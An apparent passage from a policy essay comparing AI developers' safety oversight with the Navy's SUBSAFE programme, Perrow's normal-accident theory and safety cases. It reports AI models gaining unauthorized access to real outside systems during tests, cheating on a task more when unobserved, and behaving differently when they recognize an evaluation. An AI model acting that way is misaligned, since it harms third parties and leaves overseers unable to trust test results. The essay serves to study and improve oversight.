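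OpenAI's pilot suggests that fees are only part of the problem. Transluce accepts no payment for its work, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI still approves the staff, decides what they can see, and has not settled the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027. An assessor who hopes to return has a reason to be agreeable even without a fee. Apollo's public complaint shows that some assessors will risk the relationship, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI, or a less tolerant developer, would invite such an assessor back.

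AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would have to pay for the damage, so it would have its own reason to inspect carefully. This could work well for moderately costly accidents. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because insurers have almost no past cases to base prices on, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the insurer.

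A simpler change would be for a regulator to assign private assessors to companies and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. The public would still benefit from private expertise, and no developer could choose a lenient assessor. The regulator would need to know enough to assign assessors sensibly, but far less than it would need to test every model itself. It would also have some experience to build on, since OpenAI already works with government AI testing bodies in the United States and Britain.

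Speed is a better argument for voluntary arrangements, at least for now. OpenAI announced its assessors about two months after Altman's promise. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. At a rate of one major model every 110 days, developers would release about five more in that time.

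## How far the lessons carry over to AI development

Outside assessors can criticize a model more freely than the people who train it, but they usually know less about it. The older cases had the same problem. The certifiers at Boeing knew the aircraft but worked for the company that built it, while NASA's headquarters safety office was outside the shuttle program but could not do its own detailed analysis.

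The Navy found ways to combine knowledge with independence. AI developers can copy these methods only if one organization can give authority to both the center and the people close to the work, and if AI models are enough like submarines and reactors for the methods to apply.

### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that an organization could be centralized and decentralized at once. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, explains that some systems are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into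 an accident, however hard people try to prevent it.

Tightly coupled systems need central authority, because someone who can see the whole system has to act at once. When a system is complex, only people close to the work can make sense of a strange combination of small failures, so authority needs to be local. Perrow found that risky systems were usually too centralized.

At Three Mile Island, four failures happened together, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Misleading instruments and their own training led them to make things worse. About two hours into the accident, a new arrival understood enough of what was happening to save the rest of the reactor core, which complicates any simple preference for the people already on the spot.

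AI development has both properties. Training a model to do one task better can change how it behaves on others, and an AI agent can break into a computer before managers can meet. But the coupling is much tighter for some decisions than for others. OpenAI needed an automatic stop for agents that reach the internet because people had taken two and a half hours to stop one. A public release can usually wait a week while the staff who know the model argue about an odd test result. A developer can therefore centralize the emergency stop and leave the diagnosis to those staff.

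High-reliability researchers, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, gave a more general reply to Perrow. They studied organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and argued that an organization can set standards centrally, train everyone in them and then let people decide locally. On a carrier, even junior crew members can stop a landing that looks unsafe, though they cannot order one. Naval Reactors divides authority similarly. Several people can halt a test of a new reactor plant, but only the director can authorize the reactor's first start.

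Giving many people the power to stop an operation works best when stopping is safe. A pilot can abandon a landing and try again, but a submarine that loses reactor power at depth may never surface. A developer that stops an AI training run usually loses only time and computing power, so in this respect AI developers have an easier problem than the Navy.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and found that the high-reliability theory did not explain them well. Rivalry between groups and pressure to keep operating had often prevented people from learning from their mistakes. But Sagan studied cases where something had gone wrong, while the high-reliability researchers chose organizations with good records, so neither approach can establish how often good training prevents an accident. If Hopkins is right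 that structure produces culture, shared standards may not last when managers reward people for ignoring them.

Perrow's dilemma explains only some disasters. *Accidents, Normal* classifies Challenger as an avoidable accident caused by large mistakes, rather than by a mysterious interaction of small ones. In that case, as at Texas City, people close to the work understood enough to object but lacked the authority to insist.

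### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 hazardous changes to an AI model come up for approval. An embedded reviewer who works beside the engineers notices 90 of the hazards but blocks only half of those, or 45, because the launch manager controls the reviewer's career. A central reviewer notices only 60 but blocks 95% of them, or 57.

If both reviewers have a veto, a hazard has to get past both to cause harm. The embedded reviewer lets through 55% of hazards and the central reviewer 43%. If their failures are independent, about 24% get past both (0.55 × 0.43), so together they stop about 76%.

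| Arrangement | Hazards stopped out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Embedded reviewer alone | 45 |
| Central reviewer alone | 57 |
| Both, with independent failures | 76 |
| Both, when 20 of the hazards are invisible to either | 61 |
| Both, when each is less careful because of the other | 60 |
| Central reviewer who also hears about everything the embedded reviewer notices | 91 |

The embedded reviewer would stop more hazards than the central one if they blocked more than about 63% of those they noticed, since 90 × 0.63 is about 57. Taking control of the reviewer's pay and promotion away from the launch manager might be enough. If the chief executive often overruled the central reviewer, that reviewer could block fewer than 75% of the hazards they noticed, and would then stop fewer than the embedded reviewer does.

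Shared blind spots make a second reviewer less valuable. If 20 of the hazards never appear in any test, and the original rates apply to the other 80, the two reviewers stop 61. Adding more reviewers who rely on the same tests could not raise the total above 80.

Sagan has also argued that redundant safeguards may do more harm than good. This could happen, for example, if people relax because they expect someone else to catch the problem. If the embedded reviewer notices 70 hazards instead of 90, and the central reviewer notices 40 instead of 60, together they stop only about 60, barely more than a careful central reviewer would stop alone.

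Sharing information brings the largest improvement. Between them, the two reviewers notice 96 of the 100 hazards. A central reviewer who hears about all 96 and blocks 95% of them stops 91. This is the main argument for a matrix arrangement, but it depends on the embedded reviewer reporting the hazards that the central reviewer has missed. If the embedded reviewer reports only half of them, the central reviewer stops 74.

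Reviewers also refuse safe changes. Suppose there are 900 harmless changes as well, and the embedded reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of them (18), while the central reviewer, who knows the model less well, wrongly refuses 10% (90). Using the central reviewer instead of the embedded one stops 12 more hazards but wrongly refuses 72 more harmless changes, or six for each additional hazard stopped. That trade-off is worthwhile if the hazard is a catastrophe, but not if it is an embarrassing answer.

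If only 10 of the 1,000 changes are hazardous, the number of wrongful refusals for each additional hazard stopped rises to 66. Managers who see so many false alarms may start overruling the reviewer, as the researchers who modeled NASA's independent authority feared. A developer could estimate its own rates by planting known flaws in test models, then counting how many flaws each reviewer notices and blocks, and how many sound models each refuses.

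### Thresholds that keep moving

SUBSAFE's engineers can calculate the water pressure at any depth, so they know what a submarine must withstand. AI developers are still deciding what to measure, and their tests can become too easy for the models before they decide.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. A certifier in that position depends on the developer for some of the evidence.

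However, the Navy did not wait for complete knowledge either. It set up SUBSAFE without knowing exactly why Thresher had sunk.

A provisional threshold can therefore still be useful, as long as the people who want to launch cannot loosen it after seeing the results. The invented company may have had no deep reason for requiring a model to refuse 99 hacking requests in 100. But the requirement cannot stop a launch if the launch manager can lower it to 94 on the day the model scores 94.

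### A model has no list of parts

The Navy can limit SUBSAFE to certain pipes, valves and sections of hull because a submarine has separate parts. An AI model's abilities are spread across billions of numbers, and engineers cannot pick out the ones responsible for hacking and certify only those. Replacing a valve leaves most of a submarine unchanged, but retraining a model to fix one behavior may alter others, so evaluators have to repeat many of their earlier tests.

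An auditor can list and inspect parts of the computer systems around a model, including network connections, passwords and monitoring software. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Checking a connection before a test and signing a record of the result is similar to the work of a SUBSAFE inspector.

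AI developers can also search records of past work in ways that shipyards cannot. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three of the incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found no other case as serious. But Claude did the closer review, so the search could have missed some kinds of misconduct if Claude models share a weakness in recognizing them.

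### Models that recognize a test

Unlike steel, an AI model may behave differently if it works out that it is being tested, and models now often consider the possibility. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in a UK AI Security Institute test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by the institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

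A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases in which this recognition mattered. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. The blogger cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little idea of how, or how much, the model's behavior changed.

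A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and called the results very tentative.

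OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found an effect in the other direction. It compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. peralice's added line also revealed roughly what the test measured, so the two findings may be compatible.

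If a model's behavior depends on its guess about the purpose of each test, some tests will make it look safer than it is and others more dangerous. A certifier could easily correct a constant error by requiring a higher score, but an error that varies between tests is harder to correct. An independent reviewer who uses the same tests as the building team will share the error, like the reviewers in the example who could not see 20 of the hazards.

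Records of what models do in real use are harder to distort in this way and are closer to the Navy's signed evidence. But a developer has these records only after people have started using the model, so a certifier may have to approve limited use before the best evidence exists.

### Faster releases and impatient customers

A new submarine takes about five years to build. METR published its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 exactly five months apart. If developers spent three months on final checks, as the Navy does, the checks would take up more than half of those five months.

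Even a quick evaluation can become out of date. METR (2026) completed its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23 but did not publish them until November 9. By then it had finished a different assessment with much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view of how far Anthropic had automated its research. Anthropic also had the chance to review and edit the evaluation before METR approved the final text.

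The Navy's audits of organizations suit the pace of AI development better than its audits of individual ships. Software can repeat routine checks on every version of a model. Developers can also slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for a time in 2026.

AI developers have less freedom than the Navy to accept delays. The Navy orders, pays for and uses its submarines, so a shipyard that finishes late does not usually lose the customer to a rival. An AI developer that finishes late might, so BP and Boeing are closer comparisons in this respect.

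The difference is one of degree, since the Navy also gave in to pressure when it deferred Scorpion's inspections. But a developer cannot make its customers more willing to wait by reorganizing its safety staff. Rules that hold all developers to the same requirements would help, because a company that delayed a release would then lose less to its competitors.

### Danger before release

The Navy certifies a submarine before it dives, and the crew faces little danger of sinking at depth until it does. But an AI model can harm people while it is still being trained or tested. OpenAI's prototype had no release date when it broke into Hugging Face, and similar incidents have happened in tests run by evaluators who had nothing to sell.

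The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had given the model internet access, as was standard in its tests of this kind, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

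AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of its evaluation work around October 1, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The institute is a government body with no model to release, so pressure to launch a product cannot explain its mistake. It was independent of any product team and still did not take the right precautions. Before a test begins, an evaluator needs approval from someone who understands how a model might escape. Naval Reactors, which controls a reactor's testing and first start, is a better guide here than SUBSAFE.

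### Robinson's case for nuclear-style care

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and published his reasons in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" but that its failures become more serious as AI becomes more capable. As an example, he said OpenAI had failed to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

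Robinson's remedy is "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning," as quoted in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026). A single human mistake should not be able to cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

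The opposing case is that developers learn to make AI safe by releasing it gradually. OpenAI has long defended this approach, which it calls iterative deployment. Users find problems that testers did not imagine, and the public has time to adapt to each model before a stronger one arrives. Hsu and Arnesen's work gives this argument some support, because a company that relied only on tests would have misjudged how its models behave in use.

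Learning from mistakes is reasonable when they are small, visible and reversible, such as bad travel advice from a chatbot. A model's attack on another company's computers does not meet these conditions, because the victims never agreed to take part and the developer may be unable to undo the damage. A developer that lets outsiders download a model also cannot recall it after finding a flaw. Robinson is therefore right that learning from mistakes becomes less suitable as models become more capable, even if it worked well for early chatbots.

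The Navy's sea trials are gradual too. The crew learns from experience, but only under conditions that other people have already approved. An AI developer could do the same by giving a model access to a few systems, studying the records and requiring new approval before adding more.

Robinson's comparison with nuclear power has its own difficulties. Perrow thought people should completely redesign or abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, because greater care would never be enough. *Accidents, Normal* adds that American power companies took their reactor design from the nuclear navy and enlarged it to an unsafe scale to save money. The Navy's version was smaller and did not have to produce huge amounts of power continuously. The power companies borrowed a good design without the conditions that made it safe, and AI developers could make the same mistake by copying the Navy's organization.

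### What safety engineers dislike about AI safety cases

Safety cases are the main tool that AI developers have borrowed from older industries. British nuclear engineers formally adopted them in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers use the term but have dropped much of the method.

In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep updating it until they retire the system. They identify what could cause harm, decide how to reduce each risk and record why they think the result is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York find that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. The developer tests a finished model, fails to find a dangerous ability and argues that the model is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful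 decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in tests.

The AI equivalent would cover earlier choices, such as removing some material about weapons from a model's training data or deciding against a design that performs better but obscures the model's reasoning. After training, a certifier can do little about such choices except reject the model.

Feakins and colleagues also worry about "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision they already made. They criticize one published example for offering evidence for a claim about cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two. They disagree with a suggestion that arguments about an organization's culture matter only for less capable systems. In their view, the safety of a more capable and less understood model depends more on the organization around it. If they are right, a safety case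 should explain who can refuse a release and who can overrule that refusal.

The critics' argument is persuasive because AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries. If developers leave out the methods behind that success, it is no longer a good reason to trust the result. But the critics are experts in the older methods, and AI may fit those methods less well than they expect. Aircraft engineers can predict fairly well what a bird will do to a propeller, while AI engineers often cannot predict which abilities a training run will produce, so the early chapters of an AI safety case would contain more guesses.

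Some of the criticism applies less to newer work, such as OpenAI's early guidelines for safety documentation during training. The guidelines will address that criticism better if people write the safety argument while they can still change the training.

### What developers can adopt before the requirements settle

A list of certified parts, a certificate of compliance and a waiver all depend on fairly stable requirements, because an inspector cannot certify a model's compliance with an unwritten rule and a manager cannot request a waiver from one. Developers can already use these Navy methods for network barriers, access controls and monitoring, where they can say exactly what the system should do. They are much further from being able to certify that a model will never deceive its users.

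A developer can adopt other Navy practices even if people disagree about where the danger lies. It can prevent managers responsible for a launch from deciding safety staff's pay, promotion or dismissal. It can let staff stop a test that looks unsafe and require someone more senior to give written reasons before restarting it. It can also record dissent, require the decision-maker to answer each objection, and send the objections and answers to the board before the decision takes effect.

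Protecting reviewers from dismissal also protects those who are often wrong, and written answers take time, which is short when developers release models every few months. A developer can reduce both problems by reserving the full procedure for decisions that could cause severe harm and by checking reviewers' records as well as launch managers'.

Perhaps nobody at the invented company knows whether 94 refusals in 100 is safe enough. The evaluator can still write down why the new phrasing is dangerous, and the launch manager why the extra filter should be enough. If hackers get through the filter three months later, the company can compare both predictions with what happened and set its next threshold accordingly.
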